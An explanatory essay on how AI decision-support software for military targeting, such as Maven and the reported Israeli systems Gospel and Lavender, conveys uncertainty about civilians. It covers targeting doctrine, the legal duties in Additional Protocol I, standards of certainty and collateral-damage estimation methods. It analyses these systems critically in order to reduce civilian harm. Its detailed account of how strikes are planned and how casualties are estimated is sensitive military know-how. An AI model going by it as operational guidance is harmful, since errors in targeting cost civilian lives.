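# How AI that supports targeting decisions should communicate uncertainty about civilians

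## Strike decisions, the software that supports them, and what is uncertain

Before an armed force attacks a building, vehicle or person, someone must judge that the target is lawful and that the expected harm to civilians is not excessive. Software now does much of the preparation for that judgement. It gathers drone video, satellite images, intercepted communications and older intelligence files, marks things in them that may be military, and in some cases recommends what to attack and with which weapon. Such software is a decision-support system as long as a person makes the final decision. The law of war requires that person to do everything feasible to check the target and spare civilians, and much of what they know comes from the software. How it communicates uncertainty about civilians therefore affects whether anyone checks again before a strike.

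### From intelligence record to approval

The United States has released much of its targeting doctrine, so its procedure is a convenient example. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Joint Publication 3-60* (2018) describes a repeating cycle of six phases, which can overlap: the commander issues objectives and guidance; staff develop and rank possible targets; they work out which weapons or other means could affect each one; the commander decides and assigns forces; units plan and carry out the mission; and staff assess the results.

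A planned strike on a warehouse may begin years before any war, when an intelligence analyst opens a record of where the building stands, what it looks like and what happens inside. Regional commands keep databases of such records. The analyst's hardest judgement is what the building is for, so the record contains doubt from the start. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* warns that people usually cannot observe a target's function directly, and that conclusions about it can entail "speculation and much deductive and inductive reasoning".

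A targeting officer (a "targeteer" in the Air Force) then works out how the warehouse serves the enemy and what attacking it would achieve. Staff match possible weapons to it and prepare a collateral damage estimate, a forecast of harm to civilians and civilian objects. They also check the location against the no-strike list, a database of protected places such as schools and hospitals. Civil affairs staff advise on civilians and protected sites in the area. A legal adviser, called a staff judge advocate in the US military, advises on the law of war and the rules of engagement, the force's own orders about when it may attack. All of these people advise the commander, who approves the list of targets or delegates that power. If the likely effects on civilians pass a threshold set by national authorities, the target counts as "sensitive" and the matter goes above the commander.

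After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in February 2026, former military officials described to the news site Semafor how this works in practice. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reports that US Central Command, the headquarters for the Middle East, maintains a target list that the United States has compiled over decades and that military lawyers scrutinise. Human reviewers look over the targets again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Closer study depends on these reviewers noticing an anomaly. If they do, common practice is to send the case to computer-vision software, which can compare old and new satellite images pixel by pixel.

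Other strikes don't allow time for this. Doctrine uses the term dynamic targeting for targets identified too late to be included in the plan, usually within the current 24-hour period. Some of these targets are fleeting, and the decision may take only minutes. The commander relies on guidance written in advance about what qualifies as a target and who may approve an attack. The analyst, targeting officer and lawyer do in one conversation what they would otherwise do over weeks. "Dynamic" refers to the time available, not to whether the target moves, so a building can be a dynamic target and most mobile targets can be included in a plan.

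Planned and fast strikes tend to go wrong in different ways. A planned strike can rely on extensive intelligence that nobody has updated, while a fast one relies on recent images and little earlier intelligence. Ten minutes of drone video may show a van stopping at a house, but it will rarely show who lives there.

### The systems in use

The Maven Smart System, built by the data company Palantir, is the US military's main AI-enabled platform for intelligence and targeting. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an explainer from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes a shared map that combines many data streams and shows yellow boxes around objects that computer-vision models have flagged as possible targets. From the same screen, a user can select a detection, compare the available aircraft or weapons, order a strike and watch its effects. The system also uses large language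 models, the technology behind chatbots, to summarize documents and answer typed questions.

The reporting on the Israeli systems comes largely from +972 Magazine, an Israeli-Palestinian outlet that interviewed anonymous intelligence officers in 2023 and 2024. The officers said that Gospel proposes buildings and other structures to attack, and that Lavender proposes people by rating residents of Gaza on how likely they are to belong to an armed group. They said that a third system, Where's Daddy, tracks people already marked as targets and sends an alert when one of them enters his family home. The Israeli military has denied that it uses AI to identify militants and has described Lavender as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

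How much a person really decides depends on the policy for using a system, so its name and design are not enough to tell. Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024), in *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, treat the reporting on Gospel and Lavender as a case of changing policy. On their reading, the military used the software as an aid with extensive oversight before October 2023. One person told reporters that afterwards "we put everything into automated systems". Probasco, Burtell and colleagues class this change as organisational bias, the tendency to treat faster software as a reason to assign fewer people and less time to each decision.

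Maven's growth makes that concern more serious. Cameron Stanley, who heads the Pentagon's AI office, told Congress in his *Written Statement for the Record* (2026) that Maven and a companion data platform had enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets in the Iran campaign. He later gave the period as 38 days, which comes to about 340 targets a day. He wrote in one passage of the statement that the software had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds" and in another "from weeks to hours", so it is hard to know which step either figure measures. CSIS cites a series of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a cell of roughly 20 people performed as well as one of more than 2,000 had in the 2003 invasion of Iraq, and concludes that Maven can speed up decisions without loss of rigour. But its figures cover speed and staffing, not how often targets were identified correctly.

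In a memo of 9 March 2026 obtained by DefenseScoop, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg directed officials to make Maven a "program of record", a formally approved programme with its own place in the defence budget, by the end of September (*DOD components face ‘aggressive’ timeline for Maven Smart System transition*, 2026). Feinberg wrote that the change would bring stable funding, rigorous testing standards, and clear lines of accountability. It is unclear whether the Pentagon met the deadline. In August an official was still speaking of evaluating "programmatic options" (DefenseScoop, *Pentagon appoints new Maven Smart System program director*, 2026). In late November, Vincent's *Questions about DOD’s frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand* (2026) still described permanent status as something leaders had directed, and reported that the Pentagon would not confirm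 who runs the programme.

The system has spread regardless. *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System* (Harper, 2026) reports a senior official's figures of about 50,000 users in January 2026 and over 100,000 by September. From 1 October the Marine Corps extended accounts to authorised personnel at every level of its covered commands. NATO (2026) announced that its own version had reached full technical operational capability in June.

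### Three questions inside one number

Suppose the warehouse appears on the screen with a confidence score of 90%. A confidence score is a system's measure of how likely one of its outputs is to be right. The approver needs to know which output the score describes, because a strike decision depends on three separate matters.

Target status is whether the warehouse is a lawful military target or a protected civilian object. The evidence is mostly intelligence about its use and ownership, and its status can stay the same for years and then change without any outward sign. A computer-vision score may not measure target status at all. It can show that the shape outside the door is almost certainly a lorry, but a grain merchant's lorry has the same shape as an army's.

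Civilian presence is whether civilians are in or near the warehouse at the time of the attack, and how many. It changes by the hour and depends on facts that have no bearing on target status, such as a bakery next door or families who have moved into the loading bay after losing their homes. A Where's Daddy alert, as the officers described it, reports that a man has entered his family home but gives no count of the civilians there, even though his being home makes it more likely that civilians are beside him.

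The remaining question is what the weapon would do to the people there. Part of this is physics, which engineers can test. Probasco and colleagues cite a review which found that few tactical or operational models outside physics have ever been adequately validated, so the blast forecast probably deserves more trust than the head count. An attack can also harm people far from the blast. *Deciding under algorithms*, an article by Geairon on the Red Cross's law and policy blog, gives the example of an electrical substation that serves both an army and a city. Attacking it may injure nobody at the site but still stop the water pumps and cut power to the hospital.

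A single score can hide other risks, as these invented figures show. Suppose the warehouse is 90% likely to be military, there is a 70% chance that no civilians are in or beside it, and there is a 95% chance that the weapon's effects stay inside the forecast area. If the three are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.90 × 0.70 × 0.95, or about 60%. An approver who sees only the 90% would think the strike much safer than it is. But the three are often not independent. If the warehouse is really a shelter, the file is wrong about both its status and the number of people inside, for the same reason.

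### Chance, ignorance and missing data

A probability is a number from 0% to 100% that expresses how likely something is. If a bus has come late on three of the last ten weekday mornings, 30% is a reasonable probability that it will be late tomorrow. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events occur. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about seven in ten of the days for which she gave a 70% chance of rain. Judging calibration requires many forecasts with known outcomes.

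The wording around a number can show or hide where it came from. Probasco and colleagues compare two ways a system could present the same 90%. It could display "there is a 90% chance of an uprising", or it could state that in 90% of past cases in which it observed certain indicators, unrest followed within a given number of weeks. They prefer the longer version because it reads as a record of past cases and leaves the user to judge the present one. Their preference is based on reasoning, and they did not test it on users.

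Uncertainty has two sources, which call for different responses. One is chance, which Probasco and colleagues illustrate with a fair coin. After enough flips, an observer will be very sure that heads comes up half the time but still unable to predict the next flip. Whether a passer-by will turn into the street beside the warehouse in the next two minutes is largely a matter of chance. The other source is ignorance, which further investigation could reduce. Whether the warehouse became a shelter last month has a definite answer, and a recent photograph or a call to an aid agency might supply it.

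Most real doubts combine ignorance and chance variation. Watching a market for a week might show that it fills on Fridays, which would remove some ignorance, but the exact number of shoppers next Friday at noon would still vary by chance. Ignorance gives the approver a reason to wait and find out more, if there is time. Further study cannot remove chance variation, so the approver needs another kind of precaution, such as a different hour, a wider margin of safety or no attack at all.

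A percentage alone does not show whether the uncertainty comes from civilians coming and going or from a lack of information. An analyst who has watched a building for a month and seen civilians there on half the days might put the chance of civilian presence at 50%. An analyst who knows nothing about the building might also write 50% by default. The two figures look the same on a screen, but another look at the building would change the first little and could change the second completely.

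Ignorance often starts with a data gap, meaning information that is missing, outdated, contradictory or never looked for. For example, an online listing may still show opening hours for a café that has closed, and a reader has no reason to check. War constantly produces such gaps. Geairon points to improvised repairs and informal aid routes, which databases often omit. A forecast can then leave out harm to the people who depend on them, without anyone having decided to ignore it. Enemy concealment and deception add to the problem, as does a single busy sensor that produces many records of one neighbourhood while the next has none.

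Software can also perform worse in places unlike those it was trained on. Probasco and colleagues give the example of a model that identifies flooded buildings from the air. If it was trained on images of Houston, it would not necessarily work in Germany or Russia, where the landscape differs. Users cannot always tell when performance has dropped.

Probasco and colleagues write that nobody can reduce uncertainty to zero in most real settings. Some governments hope that AI will eliminate it, and the paper quotes a Russian statement about "eliminating uncertainty in situation assessment". The US Air Force takes the same view as Probasco and colleagues in its doctrine, which calls targeting "inherently estimative" and adds that the Air Force's methods of analysis do not imply perfect knowledge.

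### What reaches the approver

Stanley described Maven to Congress as a "single-pane-of-glass" for decision-makers from the forward-deployed operator up to the president. Using one screen can save staff a lot of time. Before Maven, they moved information by hand among eight or nine separate systems, and Maven's founding director, Drew Cukor, has said they spent 97% of their time assembling data and 3% analysing it. But staff who assemble the data themselves can notice that a photograph is old or that two sources disagree. A display that combines the data can omit both facts unless its designers choose to keep them.

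The approver can still question the analyst and the lawyer, but a commander with hundreds of targets to get through needs a reason to, and that reason has to appear on the screen or in the briefing that staff prepare from it. Albergotti's sources said of the strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that reviewers who had outdated information and did not compare new images with old ones had little reason to doubt that the site was military. If the screen shows "warehouse, 90%" but not that the latest photograph is four years old, nobody has a reason to take the precaution of asking for a new one.

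## What the law requires commanders to find out before an attack

Most of the written rules on attacks are in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. They start from the principle of distinction in Article 48, which requires armed forces to tell civilians from combatants and civilian objects from military objectives (the treaty's term for lawful targets), and to attack only combatants and military objectives. A commander needs information to obey this rule, so later articles set out what an attacker must find out and what to do if doubt remains.

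### The duties in Additional Protocol I

Under Article 52(2), an object is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and if destroying or capturing it would offer a definite military advantage at the time. An army's past use of a warehouse is not enough if the army has left and doesn't plan to return. In *Uncertainty in the Law of Targeting* (2019), the military lawyers Schmitt and Schauss point out that people often neglect the requirement of military advantage. Their example is a remote bridge that some enemy troops will cross one day, but whose loss might not hamper them.

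Article 50(1) of the Protocol requires an attacker who doubts whether a person is a civilian to treat that person as one. Article 52(3) creates a similar presumption for objects that normally serve civilians, such as houses, schools and places of worship. The diplomats who drafted the Protocol between 1974 and 1977 never settled how much doubt triggers these presumptions. Australia wanted the presumption for people to last until the person's status was established. Belgium and the United Kingdom wanted it to lapse once there were reasonable grounds to think the person was about to commit a hostile act. The conference rejected both proposals.

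The proportionality rule in Article 51(5)(b) concerns harm to civilians whom the attacker is not aiming at. It prohibits an attack if the expected civilian deaths, injuries and property damage would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". The commander therefore compares a forecast of civilian harm with a forecast of military advantage, and either may be wrong.

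Article 57 turns these rules into tasks. Its general duty is to take constant care to spare civilians, and the specific duties are these:

- People who plan or approve an attack must do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military objective and has no special protection, as a hospital does.
- They must choose weapons and tactics with a view to avoiding incidental harm to civilians, or at least keeping it to a minimum. This might mean a less powerful weapon or a later hour.
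- They must refrain from an attack if they expect it to breach proportionality.
- Whoever controls an attack must cancel or suspend it on learning that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive.
- The attacker must give effective advance warning if the attack may affect civilians, unless circumstances do not permit it.
- If several targets offer a similar military advantage, the attacker must choose the one that endangers civilians least.

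The duty to verify continues even after the commander has good reason to think the target is lawful. Schmitt and Schauss argue that any doubt beyond mere speculation triggers the duty, and that the attacker must then use every feasible check to resolve the remaining doubt. If a system turns a 90% score into a green label that reads "military", it hides the 10% doubt that obliges the commander to check again.

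Warnings depend on different facts. The drafters chose "unless circumstances do not permit" over "when circumstances permit" to make warnings the norm. Attackers can omit a warning if it would lose them the element of surprise, but Schmitt and Schauss think a slight loss of surprise should not be enough, because almost every warning causes one. A warning must also work. A text message is useless without a phone network, and a leaflet is little help to people who cannot read.

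### Feasible precautions and the reasonable commander

The Protocol does not define "feasible". States usually borrow the definition in a 1980 treaty on incendiary weapons, under which feasible precautions are those that are "practicable or practically possible" given all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. A 1956 Red Cross draft had called for "all possible precautions", but government experts later objected that such absolute wording would be unworkable. Under the Dutch military manual, feasibility depends on how much choice of weapons and tactics the commander has, what intelligence is available, and how much time there is.

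Schmitt and Schauss count risk to soldiers as one military cost among several, each weighted by how likely it is. They excuse the attacker from taking a precaution only when those costs are excessive compared with the civilian harm at stake. Some writers hold that a precaution stops being feasible as soon as it adds any risk to the attacking force, a view Schmitt and Schauss call extreme. Wolf (2025), in *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems*, considers a precaution feasible when its humanitarian benefit outweighs its military cost. If the cost is slightly greater than the benefit, Wolf's test excuses the commander, but Schmitt and Schauss's does not.

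Software can change the result under either test. If a system can fetch a recent satellite image in a minute, a commander can hardly argue that checking one is impracticable. But if a force uses the time saved to attack more targets, its reviewers may have no more time to check each one.

Lawyers assess a decision to attack by asking what a reasonable commander would have done in the same circumstances with the information available at the time. If families moved into a targeted warehouse an hour before the strike and nobody could have known, their deaths do not by themselves show that the decision was unlawful.

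The standard does not protect a commander who avoided finding out. Voss (2025), in *The overlooked importance of intelligence analysis in IHL*, cites the 1987 Red Cross commentary on the Protocol, under which even "slight doubt" obliges decision-makers to call for more information and check its accuracy. Wolf cites the committee that reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia for the international war crimes tribunal. The committee wrote that a commander must set up an effective system to collect and evaluate information about potential targets. "Available" information must therefore include more than what is on the screen. If the force's database shows that a photograph is four years old but the display leaves out the date, the force had that information, even though the approver did not see it.

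Commanders also influence what information is collected. Voss, an intelligence officer in the US Air Force Reserve, writes that American commanders' lists of priority questions for intelligence rarely include civilian objects or other features of civilian life. Staff assign scarce drones and satellites according to those lists, so they gather less about civilians and can lack data on a neighbourhood because the commander never asked about it.

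### States outside the Protocol

Neither the United States nor Israel has joined this treaty, so it does not bind them, but customary law does. Customary law develops from what states generally do because they believe the law requires it. Distinction and proportionality are customary rules, and lawyers generally say the same of the precautions in Article 57. The United States disputes that the duty to choose the least dangerous of several similar targets is customary. It also reads the duty of constant care as covering only attacks, while the Red Cross commentary extends it to troop movements and other military activity.

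Customary law is less clear about how to treat people or objects whose civilian status is in doubt. NATO's 2016 targeting doctrine included a presumption of civilian status for objects but not for people. The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a restatement of the law on cyber operations, accepts the presumption for people as customary but records disagreement among its experts about objects.

From 2015 until July 2023, the Pentagon denied in its Law of War Manual that customary law contained any presumption of civilian status. Its lawyers argued that a presumption might demand more certainty than war allows and might encourage defenders to mix their forces with civilians. *The Department of Defense Updates the Law of War Manual* (2024), a note for the American Society of International Law, sets out the revised text. Commanders must now presume that people and objects are protected unless the information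 available indicates that they are military objectives. The Pentagon's general counsel at the time, Caroline Krass, called this a "legal duty" in Just Security's *Department of Defense Issues Update to DoD Law of War Manual*. She added that the Manual gives the department's view, not necessarily the whole government's.

Under the new presumption, a commander may still attack despite "some doubt" after deciding in good faith, taking feasible precautions to verify the target and meeting the other duties to reduce civilian harm. Good faith means an honest and genuine belief that the target is military. The Manual sets no fixed standard of proof, but it rules out speculation, and knowing only that someone is a man of military age is not enough. Its examples of precautions include checking no-strike lists, gathering fresh images and reviewing approved targets at reasonable intervals. Review of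 approved targets is at issue in the Minab school strike.

The retired Air Force lawyer Charles Dunlap argued in *DoD's law of war about-face is problematic for both civilians and warfighters* (2023) that the revision could endanger both civilians and troops. Other lawyers objected to the word "presumption" or feared that American forces would become too cautious. The revision also kept the Manual's requirement to take "feasible precautions", although two members of Congress, Sara Jacobs and Richard Durbin, had objected in February 2023 that the Manual did not use the Protocol's wording, "all feasible precautions".

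The 2023 text appears to be current, but the staff who help commanders apply it have changed. Human Rights Watch's *US Defense Secretary's Media Remarks on Rules of Engagement* (2026) reports that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth removed senior military lawyers, replaced the top lawyers of the Army, Navy and Air Force, and abolished "civilian environment teams" and other mechanisms meant to limit harm to civilians. These changes don't alter the rule on doubt, but they leave commanders with fewer people whose job is to raise doubts.

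### How much certainty is enough

Everyone in this debate accepts that a commander can't attack on speculation, and almost everyone accepts that certainty is too much to demand. They disagree about how sure a commander must be.

One approach is to set a threshold of certainty, or several for different situations. Under the British manual, a person gets the benefit of the doubt only if the doubt is "substantial". American rules of engagement in Afghanistan and Iraq required "reasonable certainty" that a target was legitimate. In 2013 the White House required "near certainty" about the target in counterterrorism strikes away from active battlefields, and the same certainty that no non-combatants would be hurt. The American standards were policy and were not presented as the legal minimum, but they show that forces can work with a threshold.

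Two scholars have proposed legal standards of certainty, which Schmitt and Schauss summarise. Geoffrey Corn adapts the levels of proof that American courts require for police searches. He would accept reasonable suspicion for enemy soldiers and equipment, probable cause for objects civilians normally use, and a preponderance of the evidence (more likely than not) for civilians who seem to have joined the fighting. Adil Haque requires at least a "reasonable belief", which means that the evidence that the person is a lawful target must clearly outweigh the evidence against, and that there must be enough reliable evidence to justify any belief at all. Above that minimum, he requires more certainty when less is at stake militarily, because he thinks it is worse to kill an innocent person by mistake than to spare a dangerous one who may go on to kill.

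The best argument for a threshold is that it keeps a civilian's protection from depending on how badly the attacker wants the target. A commander eager to kill a particular leader will tend to rate the leader's value highly, and a sliding scale then requires less certainty just when the commander is most tempted to skip checks. A threshold is also easier to teach, and an investigator can check afterwards whether staff met it.

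Schmitt and Schauss reject a single threshold because states and the Red Cross have consistently tied the acceptable level of doubt to circumstances. A soldier under fire cannot investigate as thoroughly as a planner with a month to spare, and a rule that ignored the difference would be either too lax for the planner or impossible for the soldier. They go further and let the target's value count. An attack is justified, on their account, when

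value of the intended effect × probability of achieving it > value of the unintended harm × probability of causing it.

"Unintended harm" here means harm to a person or object that the attacker has mistaken for a military objective. The probability on the left combines the chance that the identification is right, the chance that the weapon does what the attacker intends, and how far that result would serve the military aim. For example, killing a leader whom the group can quickly replace may achieve little. The probability on the right is the chance that the identification is wrong multiplied by the chance that the weapon kills the person or destroys the object.

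Schmitt and Schauss warn against using the formula for arithmetic, but a worked example shows what it implies. Suppose the identification is right with probability p, the weapon is equally effective whether or not it is right, and a successful strike would fully achieve the aim. The weapon's effectiveness then cancels out, leaving the condition p × value of effect > (1 − p) × value of harm. If the two values are equal, p must exceed 50%. If the harm counts nine times as much as the effect, p must exceed 90%. But if the effect counts four times as much as the harm, p only has to exceed 20%, so under the formula the commander could attack someone who was probably a civilian.

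That last result is hard to reconcile with Article 50(1). The same problem appears in Schmitt and Schauss's text, where they accept "a significant likelihood of misidentification" if the target is valuable enough. They defend this by analogy with proportionality, which already weighs civilian harm against military advantage. But proportionality applies to people near a lawful target, and no military advantage permits an attack on a known civilian. They could reply that a commander who makes an honest mistake is not attacking a known civilian, so the law must have some way to deal with the risk of mistakes. I agree that it must, but a minimum level of certainty like Haque's can do this, and urgency and danger can still affect how much certainty the commander needs beyond that minimum.

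Official texts support part of each position. Red Cross guidance from 2009 lets the standard vary with the available intelligence, the urgency, and the harm a wrong decision could do to soldiers or protected people. The revised American Manual lists similar factors and adds the expected military advantage, which brings it closer to Schmitt and Schauss's position. The claim that the standard depends on circumstances therefore has much broader support than the claim that commanders may accept more doubt when a target is valuable.

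A percentage could express a simple threshold, such as "at least 90% likely to be a lawful target". It would have to measure target status rather than, say, the shape of a vehicle, and it would need to have been checked against known outcomes. A percentage alone could not express all of Haque's minimum, because he also asks whether there is enough evidence to form a belief. American intelligence standards distinguish the likelihood of an event from the analyst's confidence in the judgement, though Voss notes that analysts sometimes mix the two. On a sliding scale, a percentage can be one input, but no percentage measures the value of a life or of a military advantage. Under either view, a score of 90% does not mean that an attack is lawful.

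Experts also disagree about how uncertain harm counts in judging proportionality. Suppose there is a 30% chance that ten civilians are in a building and a 70% chance that it is empty, and that the attack would kill anyone inside. Schmitt and Schauss would weight the harm by its probability, which gives an average of three deaths. Most of the Tallinn experts rejected this weighting. They would count all ten deaths if the commander reasonably expects the harm, and none if the possibility is merely speculative. Harvard University's manual on air and missile warfare interprets "expected" as "more likely than not", so a 30% chance would not count. A system that displays only "3 expected casualties" therefore applies Schmitt and Schauss's method without telling the commander. If it displays both the 30% chance and the ten possible deaths, the commander and the lawyer can apply the rule their own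 state accepts.

### Where verification can go wrong

Wolf divides target verification into stages and argues that the duty to do everything feasible applies to each one, because a mistake at any stage can kill civilians. He illustrates the stages with the reported uses of Lavender and Where's Daddy, without assuming that the reports are accurate.

The first step is legal qualification, in which someone decides which people or objects are lawful targets, either one by one or as a class, such as active members of a particular armed group. A mistake here exposes a whole category of civilians to attack, however well the software performs later. Wolf finds little sign that states use AI for this step, so the ordinary precautions apply, and lawyers and commanders must use the correct legal definitions and adequate evidence.

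Classification means deciding whether a person or object belongs to that class. The force must choose a method, and if people would make fewer errors without the software, having them classify without it is a possible precaution. Wolf sees no inherent reason for software to do worse. The force must also choose which features to look for. Some features are the legal test itself, such as carrying ammunition for an armed group. Others are proxies, which only tend to accompany membership. A uniform is usually a strong proxy. Changing phones often, which officers reportedly counted as a sign of militancy in Gaza, is a weak one. Systems combine many weak proxies into a score.

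For such a system, the first precaution is to measure how often it marks civilians as targets. Without that error rate, a commander can't tell whether the method is lawful or how much an improvement would help. Suppose a better set of features would halve the error rate. That would remove 100 errors from every 1,000 proposals if two in ten proposed targets are civilians, but only five if one in 100 is. Wolf's test could require the improvement in the first case but not in the second, even if the delay and computing resources were the same.

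A stricter cut-off is another possible precaution, but it misses more fighters. In Wolf's invented example, people who match every feature are fighters 99% of the time, but only half of all fighters do match every feature. Relaxing the cut-off finds more of the remaining fighters but also wrongly marks more civilians as fighters. Whoever sets the cut-off is making a decision about civilian risk that affects every later case, so the approver needs to know where it is set.

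Human reviewers can remove some of the remaining errors by asking whether a proposal looks plausible, or by checking something the software did not consider. Officers reportedly checked only whether a person Lavender had proposed was male, which could remove women the system had marked by mistake, but not civilian men. Wolf adds that plausibility checks depend on the reviewers' time and training, and on whether they can understand the system.

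Finally, the force must identify and locate the target, which means establishing that the person or building it is about to strike is the one it classified. NATO aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999 because planners had mistaken it for another building. In ordinary combat, soldiers often don't have to make this judgement separately from classification, because they can see a uniform and its wearer's position together. A system that picks a name from a database needs both judgements. It may classify a man correctly but track a phone that someone else is carrying. Possible precautions include requiring a closer facial match or using a more reliable sign of identity than a phone. Where's Daddy raises a further problem, because even a correct alert leads to an attack at the man's home. Wolf treats that mainly under the duty to choose methods that reduce harm to the people around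 him.

### From legal duty to information

Voss recommends that commanders ask how certain an analyst is and why, what else could explain the evidence, and what further intelligence might disprove the assessment. The table applies that approach to each duty. The commander still has to judge whether harm is excessive, but a system can supply much of the factual basis for that judgment.

| Duty | Question the commander must answer | Information a system would have to supply |
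|---|---|---|
| Take constant care (Article 57(1)) | Which civilians could this operation affect, including people far from the target? | Who lives in the area or depends on its services, and where nobody has looked |
| Presume civilian status in case of doubt (50(1), 52(3)) | What shows that this person or object is military, and what suggests otherwise? | Evidence on both sides, with sources and dates; whether it concerns legal status or only a proxy; "unknown" where the evidence is too weak |
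| Verify the target (57(2)(a)(i)) | What doubt remains, and which checks are feasible before the attack? | Date of the last observation; no-strike list result and the list's date; measured error rates for classification and for identification; available checks and the time each takes |
| Choose means and methods (57(2)(a)(ii)) | Would another weapon, tactic or hour reduce civilian harm? | Range of likely harm for each option; how civilian presence varies over the day; any loss of military effect |
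| Refrain from disproportionate attacks (51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii)) | Would the expected civilian harm be excessive compared with the expected advantage? | Possible numbers of civilians and the probability of each; foreseeable indirect harm; the chance that the attack achieves its aim |
| Cancel or suspend (57(2)(b)) | Has anything changed since approval? | New evidence about target status or civilian presence for as long as someone can stop the attack; a notice if observation has lapsed |
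| Warn civilians (57(2)(c)) | Can a warning reach the people affected, and would it defeat the attack? | Who needs the warning, which channels work, how long people need to leave, and the likely military cost |
| Choose the least dangerous target (57(3)) | Would another target give a similar advantage with less danger to civilians? | Comparable harm estimates for each alternative, including how complete the data are |

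## How software estimates the number of civilians near a target

The proportionality rule depends on a forecast of civilian harm, but nobody can count the people inside a building from a drone. Staff and software therefore estimate the number from things they can measure, such as floor area or mobile phone use. These estimates depend on assumptions about how people live, which war can quickly make wrong. American analysts use tables of how many people each type of building usually holds. In Gaza, Israeli officers reportedly estimated how many people were in a building by reducing its pre-war population by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who seemed to have left.

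### The American method

The American rules are in an instruction numbered CJCSI 3160.01. The Pentagon released the 2009 and 2015 versions under freedom of information law. Defense Daily reports that commands have since used a classified successor, so current practice may differ.

The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015) sets out five levels of analysis. At the first four, the analyst mainly checks whether any civilian or protected object lies inside the area where the weapon could do harm. If none does, the estimate is "low" and the analysis can stop. Analysts calculate expected casualties only at the fifth level, which covers cases that the earlier levels can't settle and some special cases, such as buildings used by both civilians and the military. A "low" estimate therefore often means only that no known civilian building is too close,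 not that anyone has estimated how many people are there.

A casualty figure takes in:

- the buildings and outdoor gathering places within reach of the weapon's effects, including protected places such as schools and hospitals
- what people use each place for
- its floor area
- how many people such a place usually holds per 1,000 square feet by day, by night and during occasional events
- how much of the place the effects would reach, and how dangerous they would be to people there.

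Suppose a block of flats has 10,000 square feet of floor space, and the table gives four people per 1,000 square feet at night (an invented figure). The analyst starts with 40 people, then lowers the number if the weapon would affect only part of the building.

The tables are meant to be cautious, so they use standard maximum densities for each activity, adjusted to local customs. The Joint Chiefs call the result a "conservative characterization" of the risk. Commands can replace a table value with an estimate based on their own observations of when people come and go, which the military calls "pattern of life". That estimate is valid only while they keep the observations current.

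But a maximum based on a building's ordinary use may be far too low in a war. A school that normally empties at four might hold hundreds of people at midnight once it becomes a shelter. Unless someone notices the change, the analyst will still use the night-time figure for an ordinary school.

### What the estimate leaves out

According to the Joint Chiefs, the method does not count civilians whose presence analysts can't predict with reasonable certainty, such as people walking or driving past. It also assumes that weapons work as designed and leaves out secondary explosions, which might occur if a strike sets off ammunition stored nearby.

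Displaced families are not on the list. Analysts can add them if they know about them, but otherwise the estimate omits them, as it does passers-by. Analysts must include any tents they see near the target. If they can't establish how many people use the tents, they apply the density for poor village or scattered rural housing, which could be much too low for a crowded camp. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2009) required images to be no more than 90 days old, or 180 days if nothing suggested a change. A family can move into a building in an afternoon, so images that meet this requirement can still miss recent arrivals.

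The 2015 text calls estimates "perishable" and says nobody may portray the fifth-level figure as a precise "casualty count". Staff must tell the commander, aloud or on the accompanying graphic, about the assumptions, errors and uncertainties behind the techniques they used to reduce harm, and about the quality of their information. However, the casualty worksheet uses a single density for each time of day and has no step for calculating a range.

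That single figure can determine whether the decision is made by the local commander or someone more senior. With a casualty cut-off of 15, the local commander decides on a strike if the estimate is 14, but a more senior authority decides if it is 16, even if the real number could easily be 5 or 30. Below the cut-off, much depends on how the commander interprets the estimate. The Joint Chiefs write that the estimate should not be the sole reason to delay an attack on a lawful target. CICDE (2014), the French armed forces' centre for joint doctrine, likewise presents its method as "a decision-support tool rather than a restrictive framework".

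### The reported method in Gaza

Just Security's *Lies, Damned Lies, and Statistics* describes the Israeli method on the basis of press reports. The military divides Gaza into 620 sectors, each the size of several city blocks. An automatic system uses signals at mobile phone towers to estimate how many phones are active in each sector. Comparing phone and Wi-Fi use with pre-war levels gives an estimate of the share of residents who remain. Officers then assume that every building in the sector has emptied at the same rate:

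estimated occupants = the building's pre-war residents × the share of the sector's residents thought to remain.

If half the sector's residents appeared to have left, the software counted a house that had held ten people as holding five. Officers typically did not check this estimate by watching the house before the strike.

Several investigations support this account. In an April 2024 investigation of Lavender, archived by the AI Incident Database, +972 Magazine reported that automated software miscalculated the number of non-combatants in each household. In December 2024, The New York Times reported that the Israeli military often relied on a "crude statistical model" based mainly on phone use, according to The Nightly's *Israel loosened rules of engagement at start of Gaza war*.

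Human Rights Watch (2024) found data on 620 blocks in the source code of the Israeli military's evacuation website, where it had apparently been published by mistake. For each block, the data gave population movements, the number of attacks so far and population figures consistent with a ten-year-old census. Human Rights Watch could not confirm how the military used the data, but the data resembled what journalists had seen at the Israeli southern command, where a large map coloured each block by how much of its population had evacuated. Officers told the journalists that the map informed what the military could do in each place and which types of weapons it would use.

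Phone activity is a poor measure of how many people have stayed, because it misses those who can't connect. Israel had cut the power lines to Gaza, the territory's only power station had stopped, and attacks had damaged the phone network. A family with a dead battery looks the same in the data as a family that has fled. If half of the people who stay can't connect, a sector where 50% of residents remain will appear to have only 25%.

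The method can miss people without phones, such as children. Gaza had about 1.04 million active mobile subscriptions before the war and a population of 2.3 million. The method can still count people without phones if whole households leave together, because it assumes that all residents leave at the same rate. If the people with phones leave and the others stay, it undercounts those who remain. Just Security points out that young children, elderly people and people with disabilities may not carry phones, and frail people are also less able to leave.

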